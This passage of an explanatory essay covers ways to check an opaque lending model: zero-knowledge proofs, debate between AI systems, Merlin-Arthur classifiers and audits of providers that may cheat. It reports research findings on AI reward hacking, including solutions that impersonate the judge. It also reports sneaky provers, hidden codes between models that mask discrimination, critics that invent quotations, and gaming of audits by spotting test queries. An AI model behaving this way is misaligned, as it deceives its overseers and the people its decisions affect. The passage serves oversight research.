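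The proof then has to cover the model's prediction for every variant and the weighted sum that LIME fits to those predictions. Repeating the search for the best fit inside the proof would be slow, so ExpProof checks the result instead. Every fitting problem of this kind has a companion problem, called its dual, and no solution to the dual can have a value above the smallest possible error. Suppose the bank's fit has an error of 5.02 and the bank also presents a dual solution with a value of 5.01. The best possible fit must lie between them, so the bank's fit is at most 0.01 worse than the best:

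bank's error − smallest possible error ≤ bank's error − dual value = 0.01.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three public datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 inputs. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 variants and named five features. The server had 64 processors and 256 GB of memory, but the researchers did not explicitly split the work among the processors. For standard LIME on the neural networks, each proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 KB.

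Forests took longer, and so did BorderLIME, a version that first looks for a nearby file with the opposite decision and explains that one. These are the averages for the settings that the researchers consider most practical:

| Model and method | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
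| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

One such server could prove about 1,230 explanations a day, at 1.17 minutes each. That would be enough for many lenders if their models were this small. The applicant could check her proof on a phone, though she would need software from someone she trusts.

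### What a proven explanation leaves open

The proof makes the applicant practically certain that the bank ran LIME on the committed model, but it doesn't settle whether the bank discriminated, which is what she wanted to know. It has the same effect as a regulator fixing the method in advance. In the earlier example, a harmless-looking explanation would again raise her belief that the model is fair from 50% to 75%. Cryptography cannot raise it further, because LIME can produce a harmless-looking explanation of a discriminatory model even when run honestly.

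LIME's output may also tell the applicant very little if she is far from the boundary between refusals and acceptances, because the model may refuse every variant of her file, leaving no differences to explain. BorderLIME is meant to address this problem, and in the tests its explanations matched the model at least as well as those of standard LIME. But someone still has to choose how wide an area LIME covers, and a proof that the bank used the announced width does not show that the width was sensible.

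The bank can also choose a model whose explanations look harmless before it commits. It could commit to a model like those Slack and colleagues used to fool LIME and still send every customer a valid proof. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a proof that the bank trained the model properly. Such a proof would rule out weights set by hand, but the bank would still choose the training data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a system that does prove training, and they say it does not protect against manipulated data.

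A proof also doesn't guarantee that the inputs are genuine. The applicant can check that the bank used her real income of £30,000, because she can see her own file, but she can't check the neighbourhood rating of 5, which the bank assigned. If staff give minority neighbourhoods low ratings, the discrimination happens before the model runs, and the proof will still be valid. A credit bureau could sign the data it supplies, and the bank could prove that the signature was valid, but this would only show where the data came from.

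Bad inputs can also get in by accident. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving fairness figures to US bank supervisors. During development, a special code in public mortgage data that did not represent a real measurement distorted both the proofs and the fairness figure. In response, the team published its rules for cleaning the data and committed to them.

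Finally, the proof shows that the committed model produced this refusal, but it shows nothing about the people who got loans. A loan officer could override the model's refusals of white applicants, and those applicants would have no reason to ask for a proof.

ExpProof doesn't solve the bank's original problem either. It is designed to reveal nothing beyond what the decisions and explanations reveal, but a rival can still collect the explanations to copy the model. The bank would give away less if it proved the answer to a single question.

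### Proving a property instead

In ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the provider commits to its model and training data and proves that it trained the model on that data. The receiver can then ask any computable question about the model and data, and the provider returns the answer with a proof that it is correct.

The applicant could ask whether the model would have made the same decision if her neighbourhood rating had been 15, the average for all applicants. Her score would have been 60 + 45 = 105 instead of 75. The cut-off is 101, so the bank could not prove that the decision would have stayed the same. She would learn that she was refused the loan because of her neighbourhood rating, but not how many points the rating was worth.

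A zero-knowledge proof also solves the problem of the regulator in Glazer and Rubinstein's example, who could look up only one of two interest rates. It can show that two hidden values are equal without revealing either. Arms control researchers have borrowed this idea for inspecting nuclear warheads.

Proving a comparison also takes less computation than proving an explanation. ExpProof has to prove 300 predictions for each LIME explanation, while a comparison for one applicant needs only two. Even a test of the whole model can require fewer predictions than one explanation. At the average rate that Le Merrer and Trédan found, a test with random pairs of files needs 107 pairs, or 214 predictions. For the rarest kind of discrimination, it needs 1,704 pairs, or 3,408 predictions. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of predictions, the larger test would take about 13 minutes at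 ExpProof's speed, and the bank would need to run it only once for each version of its model.

The examiner has to pick the pairs after the bank has committed to its model, because a provider that knows the test cases in advance can prepare a model that passes on them and behaves differently on new ones. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that six of nine published schemes were at least partly exposed to this.

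The two sides must also agree on which inputs to change. Many lenders' models do not take ethnicity as an input, so the examiner has to change stand-ins such as the neighbourhood rating. The bank may reply that the neighbourhood is a legitimate measure of risk. Cryptography cannot settle that dispute, but a court can do so without seeing the model, because the question is now which inputs a lender may use. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) presents a framework for zero-knowledge audits, with a case study on financial risk. It also gives proofs a limited role, as evidence that auditors can use in a wider assessment of compliance.

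FairProof, an earlier system from members of the ExpProof team, goes beyond testing pairs by proving to a customer that the model treats people similar to her in the same way, whatever group they belong to. This comes close to the applicant's question, but the method is practical only for tiny networks so far. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) report in *OATH* that the proof takes about four minutes per customer for a network with 130 parameters.

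Comparing approval rates between groups is easier. Uddin and colleagues used 32,768 US mortgage applications from 2022 to prove the gap between two groups' approval rates under their model. They divided the applications into 32 batches, and each proof took less than four seconds. The result was within 0.3 percentage points of the gap in the full test data. Two designs without batches failed, one because its sums overflowed after a few thousand applications and the other because the software could not prepare it in a reasonable time. The demonstration selected the applications using a random string published beforehand, so an examiner worried about cherry-picking would need to supply a new string after the bank had committed.

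Unlike paired tests, the approval gap can reveal discrimination through a stand-in that nobody thought to change. But even a large gap would not prove unequal treatment, since the groups may have different incomes.

The figure is also subject to sampling error. If the 32,768 applications were split evenly between two groups with approval rates near 60%, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 1.1 percentage points. A supervisor who allows a gap of 2 points could therefore pass a bank whose true gap is nearly 3, even if the proof of the sample's gap is flawless.

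A bank could instead prove that it trained its model in an approved way. Confidential-PROFITT, described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proves that a decision tree was trained under fairness constraints. This gives the applicant weaker evidence than a paired test of the finished model, because the bank supplied the training data. A proof of training is more useful if she wants to know how different training conditions would have changed the model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran this kind of audit on a film recommender by training it twice, with a proof each time, for a total of $8,456. A bank could do the same to show how its lending would change if it trained the model without neighbourhood ratings.

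If the applicant suspects discrimination, she should ask for a paired test, because a proven LIME explanation would not address her suspicion. If she wants to know how to get a loan next time, a proven counterfactual is better than either. The bank would only have to prove a single prediction, that its model accepts her file with an income of £43,000, which gives 86 + 15 = 101 points. It would also have to keep the same model long enough for her to use the advice, and she could use the commitment to check whether it had.

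Property proofs still reveal a little about the system, because the receiver learns the answers. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so a thousand answers would not be enough to copy a network with hundreds of precise weights. A simple score with only 10,000 possible pairs of weights is easier to copy, because 14 yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 16,384 possibilities, so 14 well-chosen questions can identify the right pair. The bank therefore has a legitimate reason to limit the number of questions, but someone else should probably set the limit.

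### Checking the decisions that customers actually received

The paired test and the approval gap both concern the committed model, but the bank may use a different one for real applications. The bank could attach a proof to every decision, but it would have to generate each one while the customer waited, and approved customers would rarely check theirs.

Franzese and colleagues designed OATH to avoid both problems. Each customer sends her file to the bank and a commitment to it to an auditor. The bank answers immediately without a proof, which adds only about a quarter of a second to the exchange. Later, the auditor selects some decisions, and the bank must prove that each one came from the committed model and that the model treated groups of customers fairly. The customers' commitments prevent the bank from altering their files before the audit, and the auditor sees neither the files nor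 the model.

According to Zhang and colleagues, OATH reduces the number of predictions that need proof from one million to 7,600. If the bank used a different model for 0.1% of its decisions, the chance of 7,600 random checks all missing it would be 0.999⁷⁶⁰⁰, or about 1 in 2,000. If it did so for only 0.01%, it would have a 47% chance of escaping detection. The checks would therefore almost certainly catch a bank that discriminates as a matter of policy, but they might miss an officer who helps a few friends.

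This works only if approved customers also send commitments, so a lender would have to build the step into its application form. It also covers only decisions that pass through the system. If the lender refuses someone and an officer calls her the next day with an offer, the auditor will see the refusal but not the offer.

### Which models are small enough

The cost depends on the size of the model and on how much the proof shows:

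| What the provider proves | Largest model | Reported cost | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran LIME correctly for one customer | Network with two layers of 16 units | 1.2 minutes | Yadav and colleagues |
| It treats people similar to one customer alike | Network with 130 parameters | About 4 minutes | Franzese and colleagues |
| It treated groups of real customers fairly (OATH) | Network with 42.5 million parameters | 115 days (estimate) | Zhang and colleagues |
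| Its model has a certain fairness score (FairZK) | Network with 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | Zhang and colleagues |
| Its language model produced one output (zkLLM) | 13 billion parameters | 15 minutes, with graphics processors | Zhang and colleagues |

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues report that an audit with ZkAudit cost as little as $10 for a recommender and $108 for an image classifier. They compare the $8,456 cost of training the recommender twice with the $13 million that a large US company pays on average for a financial audit.

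FairZK is by far the fastest on large networks because it calculates an upper limit on the approval gap from the network's weights and general statistics about the population, without running the model on anyone's records. Zhang and colleagues generated the proof on an ordinary laptop, although the file was over a gigabyte.

The limit is too loose to be much use for estimating the gap. An approval gap cannot exceed 1, but one network trained on German Credit had a measured gap of 0.014 and a fairness score of 301. A network trained on census data had a gap ten times as large but a score of 98, so a lower score does not always mean a fairer model. The scores did rank networks correctly when the networks shared a design and a dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest publishing reference scores for each design, but the applicant would still not learn how large the bank's gap was.

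Proofs are much harder for language models. If each output takes 15 minutes to prove, the 300 predictions behind one LIME explanation would take 75 hours, compared with half an hour for a single pair. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls proofs computationally prohibitive for larger models with tens of billions of parameters and proposes secure hardware instead. The provider runs the model in a protected part of a processor, and the processor signs a record of which program it ran.

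Uddin and colleagues compare the two approaches for bank supervision. Secure hardware runs at nearly normal speed and is easier to set up, but the supervisor has to trust the company that made it. Researchers have also broken into such hardware, in the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks. A bank and its regulator can probably agree on a chip maker, but parties with more to fear from each other may not.

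Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that all these proofs need the provider's cooperation. Their own method requires less of the provider and hides the auditor's questions among many others. What the applicant can infer from a refusal depends on how hard the proof is to produce. If a bank uses a small credit model and could prove the results of a paired test in minutes, an honest bank has little reason to decline, so she can treat a refusal as a bad sign. If the bank uses a large language model, even an honest bank would probably decline, so she can infer almost nothing from a refusal.

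## Letting an opponent challenge the explanation

When a model is too large for cryptographic proofs, the applicant can still benefit from someone who wants to prove the bank wrong. Suppose a judge orders the bank to let an expert hired by the applicant run its model. The expert then has the access to find a false step in the bank's case and a reason to look for one. The judge could never check the whole case, but she may be able to check a step the expert disputes.

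A single counterexample can refute some claims. If the bank says that changing the neighbourhood rating never changes a decision, the expert can search thousands of files for two that differ only in that rating but get different decisions, and the judge needs to run only those two. Claims about totals are harder to refute, because no single file contradicts them.

### Narrowing a long claim to one step

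Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, show how an opponent can refute a false total, using the number of primes below some large number as their example. The same procedure works for loans. Suppose the bank has committed to its model and says that it approves 5 of 8 test files from minority applicants. The true number is 4. The expert knows this because he has run all eight, but the judge has time to run only one. She asks the bank to split its total into two halves, lets the expert say which half is false, and repeats this until one file is left:

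| Files in dispute | Bank's total | True total | How the bank splits its total | What the expert disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 in files 1–4, 2 in files 5–8 | Files 1–4 |
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 in files 1–2, 1 in files 3–4 | Files 1–2 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 | File 1 approved, file 2 approved | File 2 |

The judge runs file 2, the model refuses it, and the bank loses. Splitting its totals differently would not have saved the bank, because a false total must have at least one false part. An honest bank is safe whichever parts the expert challenges, because all its numbers are correct. Eight files take three splits and a million take about 20, but the judge never has to run more than one file.

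Irving and colleagues want to train AI systems by having them debate. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides which one gave her the most true and useful information. Each system is rewarded only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say researchers must test for each kind of question.

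Irving and colleagues support the claim with a theorem about a judge who can only do calculations whose length stays manageable as the question grows. If an adviser gives her solutions, she can also solve problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. With two opponents who play perfectly, she can get the right answer to any question in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can work out with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes counting the primes and finding the winner of a game of Go with a limited number of turns. But the theorem assumes that the opponents have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake, so they treat it as an analogy.

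Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two agents argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. This raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose pixels but not alter them. Irving and colleagues consider this essential, because two people cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin. An expert would be in the same position if the bank never let anyone run its model.

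### When rival speakers bring out the facts

Economists had already studied competition between human advocates. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that such competition brings out all the relevant information, provided that the listener can verify what she is shown. They found that a sophisticated listener who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition, because she can draw conclusions from what a party withholds. If she lacks that knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

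Gentzkow and Kamenica write that full disclosure in this model requires some party to want the truth known, whatever it is. The bank in the earlier example published only the best three of its ten group comparisons. A charity with the same ten results would publish the worst ones, and a reader would not need to know how many comparisons there were. But if the only other party with the results were a rival lender with equally bad figures, neither lender would want to publish the worst ones.

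The rules of the debate also matter. Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), in *Debates and Decisions*, consider a listener who has time for only two pieces of evidence. Suppose the bank has test reports on five loan products, and each report favours either the bank or the applicant. Both sides have read all five and cannot misquote them. A regulator wants to side with whoever has more reports in their favour. There are 32 equally likely combinations, and the number she gets wrong depends on the rules:

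| What the regulator asks for | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Any two reports that favour the bank | 10 |
| Two reports that favour the bank, both on products 1–3 or both on products 4–5 | 4 |
| One report from each side at the same time (best rule) | 5 |
| One report from the bank, then one in reply (best rule) | 3 |
| The bank names three favourable reports, and the applicant's side tries to refute one | 0 |

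In the debate with three mistakes, the regulator announces beforehand which replies will count. If the bank shows its report on product 1, for example, the applicant's side can win only with the report on product 2. A reply about any other product suggests that the report on product 2 favoured the bank. So the applicant's side may lose with an equally strong report.

An opponent who only presents his own evidence barely improves on the best rule for a single speaker. He helps much more when he can challenge the bank's claims. In the last row, a bank with at least three favourable reports can truthfully name three, while any other bank has to include one that isn't favourable. The regulator reads at most one report and never makes a mistake.

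### A helpful prover and a deceptive one

Designers can also build an opponent into the model that makes the decisions. In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, a program called Arthur decides each case without seeing the full file. Another program, Merlin, selects a few entries for Arthur to use, and these entries serve as the explanation. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, point out that the two programs can be accurate even when the explanation is uninformative, because they can develop a private code. Suppose every photograph of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. If Merlin shows only sea when there is a boat and only sky when there is an island, Arthur will always be right. But someone who sees a patch of sky learns nothing about what in the photograph indicates an island.

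A deceptive program called Morgana makes this code useless. It selects entries that will lead Arthur to the wrong answer, and Arthur does not know which program sent them. For instance, Morgana can show the sky from a photograph of a boat. Arthur learns during training to answer "don't know" when the evidence is ambiguous, so Merlin has to select entries that really distinguish boats from islands.

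Anyone with test data can measure how well this works:

- **Completeness:** given Merlin's entries, Arthur classifies at least a share 1 − ε_c of each class correctly.
- **Soundness:** Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class in at most a share ε_s of each class.

Wäldchen and colleagues use these two numbers to guarantee the precision of the explanations. For a refused applicant, precision is the probability that another person with the same entries would also be refused. Its average over all cases is at least

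1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

Here B measures how unequal the two classes are in size, and α is Morgana's success rate compared with Merlin's. With two equal classes (B = 1), error rates of 5%, and α = κ = 1, precision is at least 0.95 − 0.05/1.00 = 90%. If Morgana is a tenth as successful as Merlin (α = 0.1), the guarantee drops to 0.95 − 0.5/1.45, or about 60%.

A large κ weakens the guarantee in the same way. κ is large when some entries are spread thinly over one class but concentrated in a few cases of the other. Merlin can then use uninformative entries as a code, and Morgana can exploit that code only in those few cases. Nobody can yet confirm that κ is small for a complex dataset. The researchers assumed it was small in their tests on handwritten digits, and the measured precision never fell below the guarantee.

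Wäldchen and colleagues also tested whether the method could stop a provider from hiding discrimination. They used census data to train the classifier, Arthur, to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for showing a person's sex. Merlin could show only one entry per person. Without Morgana, Merlin learned to send "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so Arthur could discriminate while the explanations looked harmless. When the researchers required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed sex again. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide it, but accuracy fell to 45% and the discrimination stopped.

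The researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from the data because Merlin can use them to signal sex. A bank's Merlin could use postcode to signal ethnicity in the same way.

An auditor can check soundness with her own Morgana, but that Morgana must be as powerful as the bank's Merlin. This is feasible for small files, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven entries out of 14. The larger obstacle is that the bank would have to make its decisions with Arthur, because the method cannot explain a model that the bank already uses.

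### Training models to give answers that others can check

Prover-verifier training uses a similar pair of roles for written solutions. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, the prover, on school mathematics problems with known answers. They rewarded it in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, rated as correct, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that got the same rating. They alternated this with training the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

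Kirchner and colleagues studied legibility, meaning how easily a reader can check a solution. A prover trained only to be correct became the most accurate, but people with limited time had trouble judging its work. The game kept solutions legible, but accuracy fell between that of the untrained prover and that of the prover trained only for correctness. They call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, because the errors became subtler. A bank that trained its own prover could therefore end up with one that is very good at deceiving people.

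This kind of training could make it easier to check whether a reported approval gap follows from the data, but it would not show why a model refused somebody. Kirchner and colleagues separate legibility from explainability because a reader can confirm that a solution is right without knowing how the model found it.

### What happened when people and models judged debates

In two early studies of AI debate, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debates between strong models helped weaker judges answer questions about stories, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), training debaters to win led to better verdicts on similar questions.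 The benefit was less reliable in experiments where the judge could see everything, so some of the earlier gains may have come from debaters quoting passages that the judge had not read.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave the judge the problem and a proposed answer. In the baseline, known as consultancy, the proposer argued for its answer alone. In the debate, a critic could agree or disagree. They scored judges out of 100 on how well they recognised both right and wrong answers:

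| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debate compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

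Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. The unsuccessful judges tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. However, the same researchers added mathematics in a follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and again found gains only for judges above some level of ability.

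A very weak judge may do better if the two sides work together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that the weakest judges gained 6.3% on average when two models resolved their disagreement step by step instead of debating, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. The bank and the applicant's expert are unlikely to cooperate like this, and if they did, the judge would have to consider whether they had agreed to leave something out.

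Debate made human judges more accurate in an experiment with 507 participants. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life, and to choose again after seeing two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate them. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. It did not improve when a single adviser argued for one statement instead (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The accuracy of a weighted vote among several judges rose more, from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after.

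Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related subject after the debate. They take the increase from 50.6% to 58.4% to mean that the benefit carried over, but it was not statistically significant. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

In those experiments, the models did not learn from the debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge scored solutions without a critic, the solver learned reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task well). By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge. Its accuracy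 on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined.

When a critic received whatever share of the reward the solver lost, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. They tested only mathematics, and expect that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on questions of value. Whether neighbourhood is a fair measure of risk is a question of value.

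### Opponents who collude and judges who are swayed

An opponent's challenge is only useful if the opponent wants to win. Suppose the applicant's expert would earn £50,000 for exposing discrimination, and the exposure would cost the bank £3 million. The bank could secretly pay the expert any amount between those figures to stay quiet, and both would be better off. In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, no such deal can benefit both sides, because whatever one gains the other loses. In real disputes, the expert's fee is usually less than the bank's potential loss, so a bribe could benefit both.

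Even the suspicion of a deal between the bank and the expert makes his silence less convincing. Suppose the applicant thinks there is a 25% chance that the bank is fair, and that an honest expert would find discrimination 80% of the time if it existed and never accuse a fair bank. If he finds nothing, her odds that the bank is fair rise from 1/3 to 1/3 × (1/0.2) ≈ 1.67, or a 63% chance. If she also thinks there is a 50% chance that the bank has bought him, she can expect him to expose a discriminating bank only 40% of the time, so his silence should raise her belief that the bank is fair to just 36%.

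Even without colluding, AI debaters may well miss the same errors if they share a model. Carro and colleagues used two copies of one model, and Kenton and colleagues had one model play both sides. In what they call a relatively mild test, Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge, including by defending the solver's errors. The rewards still set the two against each other, and the solver returned to roughly its usual accuracy. But the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts were worse than usual.

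How an argument sounds may also sway a judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words solved this, though a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error. When they made the judge weaker, the critic made up quotations and used capital letters for emphasis, and the judge often believed the critic. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more accurate, even though the solver used similar tactics.

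Adding judges does not always help. Carro and colleagues found that on panels of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. The pattern reversed on panels of different models.

A lie might still be harder to defend if debaters argue less well for things they do not believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect, but on questions with no correct answer. The same effect could also help a debater who sincerely believes something false.

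The judge can protect herself by basing her verdict on what she can check. If the expert gives her two files and says the model treats them differently, she can run the model on both and ignore how well he speaks.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The expert in the counting example always knew which half of the total was false. But sometimes an opponent can be sure a conclusion is wrong without being able to find the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

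*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) uses prime numbers to show how an opponent can know that an explanation is false without being able to find the error. Suppose someone multiplies two huge secret primes and claims that the result is prime. He divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Of these 1,000 statements, 999 are true. His opponent can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. To identify the false statement, she would have to find them, which could take longer than anyone can wait. If she picks a range at random, she has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. The liar may not know which range contains the factor either.

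A bank could cause similar trouble with a statistical defence built from thousands of small adjustments. The expert might show that the overall result cannot be right without being able to identify which adjustment is wrong. A judge therefore has good reason to prefer a paired test of the model, where the expert can run each pair himself.

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of picking a false one. She can give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance and still reject the conclusion, since it depends on all of them. The other side must then identify a step where her estimate is wrong. A liar who does not know where the flaw is can gain very little, because the opponent's estimate for a true step is off by only 0.1 percentage points.

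A dishonest opponent could use the same reply against an honest argument that needs all 1,000 steps. The guarantee therefore covers only arguments whose conclusions hold despite small errors in the estimates. It also assumes that both sides play well, which trained language models may not do.

An honest debater also needs enough computing power to make its case. The theorem by Irving and colleagues assumes both sides have unlimited computing power, so in practice a liar with more computers might win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even if its computing time is limited and its opponent's is not. An applicant whose expert has one server could then compete with a bank that has a data centre, but only on questions that fit such a protocol.

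## Testing behaviour when the tested party may cheat

The applicant's expert could show that the bank treats two files differently without asking the bank for its reasons. A regulator can do the same on a larger scale by measuring the bank's decisions and ignoring its explanations, so the bank gains nothing by choosing those explanations carefully. The bank can still cheat if it can tell which files come from the regulator, because it can then decide those files differently. We assume for now that the regulator wants the truth, whoever pays her.

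### How two answers can hide a gap

Suppose the regulator wants to measure the gap in approval rates between white and minority applicants, and allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points. She sends the bank 200 test files from each group. The bank's model approves 120 of the white applicants (60%) and 108 of the minority applicants (54%). The gap is 6 points, so the bank should fail.

The bank can see this before it replies. It changes two of the minority refusals to approvals, which raises that rate to 55%, and passes. The changes cost it nothing, because nobody receives a loan from a test file, and it goes on refusing similar people who apply in earnest. Godinot and colleagues prove how many answers a cheat has to alter:

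altered answers ≥ (true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group = (0.06 − 0.05) × 200 = 2.

They give the same example, in which altering two of 400 answers hides a gap of 0.01. Unequal groups make cheating even easier. If only 40 of the 400 files came from minority applicants, altering one of their answers would move the gap by 0.025.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, call the approval gap the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, because it depends only on the answers, not on whether they are right. They also write that current practice requires auditors to notify a platform before an audit, so the bank rarely has to guess whether it is being tested.

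Audits have gone wrong in practice. Godinot and colleagues mention two cases involving Facebook. Its algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation, and errors in data from Facebook undermined published research. Both cases left researchers with a misleading picture of the platform, though neither proves that Facebook meant to deceive them.

### Planting questions with known answers

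The regulator can mix in control questions, using files for which she already knows the bank's real decision. Customers could supply these files by handing over their applications and the bank's decision letters. If the bank refused a customer in March and approves the identical file in the audit, it has to account for the difference.

Let n be the number of files, m the number of altered answers, k the number of control questions, and q the chance that the bank fails to recognise a control question. Godinot and colleagues calculate the chance of catching the bank as

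1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

With 20 control questions that the bank cannot recognise (q = 1), this is 1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰, or about 9.5%. If the bank recognises one in five of them, the figure falls to 7.7%.

The formula treats each control question as an independent draw. If the files are all distinct, the regulator would need to know the real decisions on 360 of the 400 to have a 99% chance of catching at least one of two alterations. She could then measure the gap from those decisions without asking the bank anything.

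Larger frauds are easier to catch. Hiding the whole gap of 6 points takes 12 alterations, and 20 control questions would expose at least one of them 46% of the time. Cheats whose real gap is only just above the limit are therefore the hardest to catch.

### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues propose to make the bank answer many more questions than the regulator will read. The audit has four steps:

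1. The regulator and the bank agree on a large pool of files that resembles the bank's real applicants.
2. The bank decides every file in the pool and sends the regulator a cryptographic digest of its answers, which works like a commitment.
3. The regulator picks some files at random, adds her control questions, and reads only those answers, without the bank learning which ones.
4. She calculates the approval gap and compares the control answers with the decisions she already knows.

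The third step uses private information retrieval, a method for reading an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry. Suppose the pool has four files and the bank's answers are 1, 0, 0, 1, where 1 means approval. To read the fourth answer, the regulator writes down 0, 0, 0, 1 and encrypts each number separately, so the bank cannot tell the zeros from the one. The encryption still allows the bank to multiply each hidden number by its own answer and add up the results:

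(1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1.

The bank holds this total only in encrypted form. The regulator decrypts it and learns that the bank approved the fourth file.

In tests by Godinot and colleagues, reading an answer took about a millisecond with a 128 KiB database, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers. At that speed, reading 400 answers takes less than half a second. With an 8 GiB database, each reading took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude the preparation beforehand, and the bank must also run its model on the whole pool.

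Godinot and colleagues say that the regulator learns only the answers she asks for, which matters to a bank that wants to keep its model secret. But private information retrieval by definition only hides her choice of answers from the bank, so the bank should check that the version in use also hides its other answers from her.

### How much harder does this make cheating?

A bank that doesn't know which answers the regulator will read has to reduce the gap across the whole pool. It also needs a safety margin, because the files she picks may happen to show a larger gap than the pool does. Godinot and colleagues prove that the bank passes with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it reduces the pool's gap to

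allowed gap − √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min),

where n_min is the number of files she reads from the smaller group.

Suppose the auditor reads 20,000 files from a pool of 50,000, and the two groups are equal in size in both the pool and the sample. For a 95% chance of passing (δ = 0.05), a bank needs its gap in the pool to be about 3 points below the limit. If the gap is 6 points and the limit is 5, the bank would reduce the gap to 2 points, which takes 991 alterations. In an ordinary audit of 20,000 files, it would need 100.

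The theorem says how many alterations are enough, but fewer may do. By a standard approximation for random samples, about 470 would already give the bank a 95% chance. A bank willing to gamble could alter 250 and pass about half the time:

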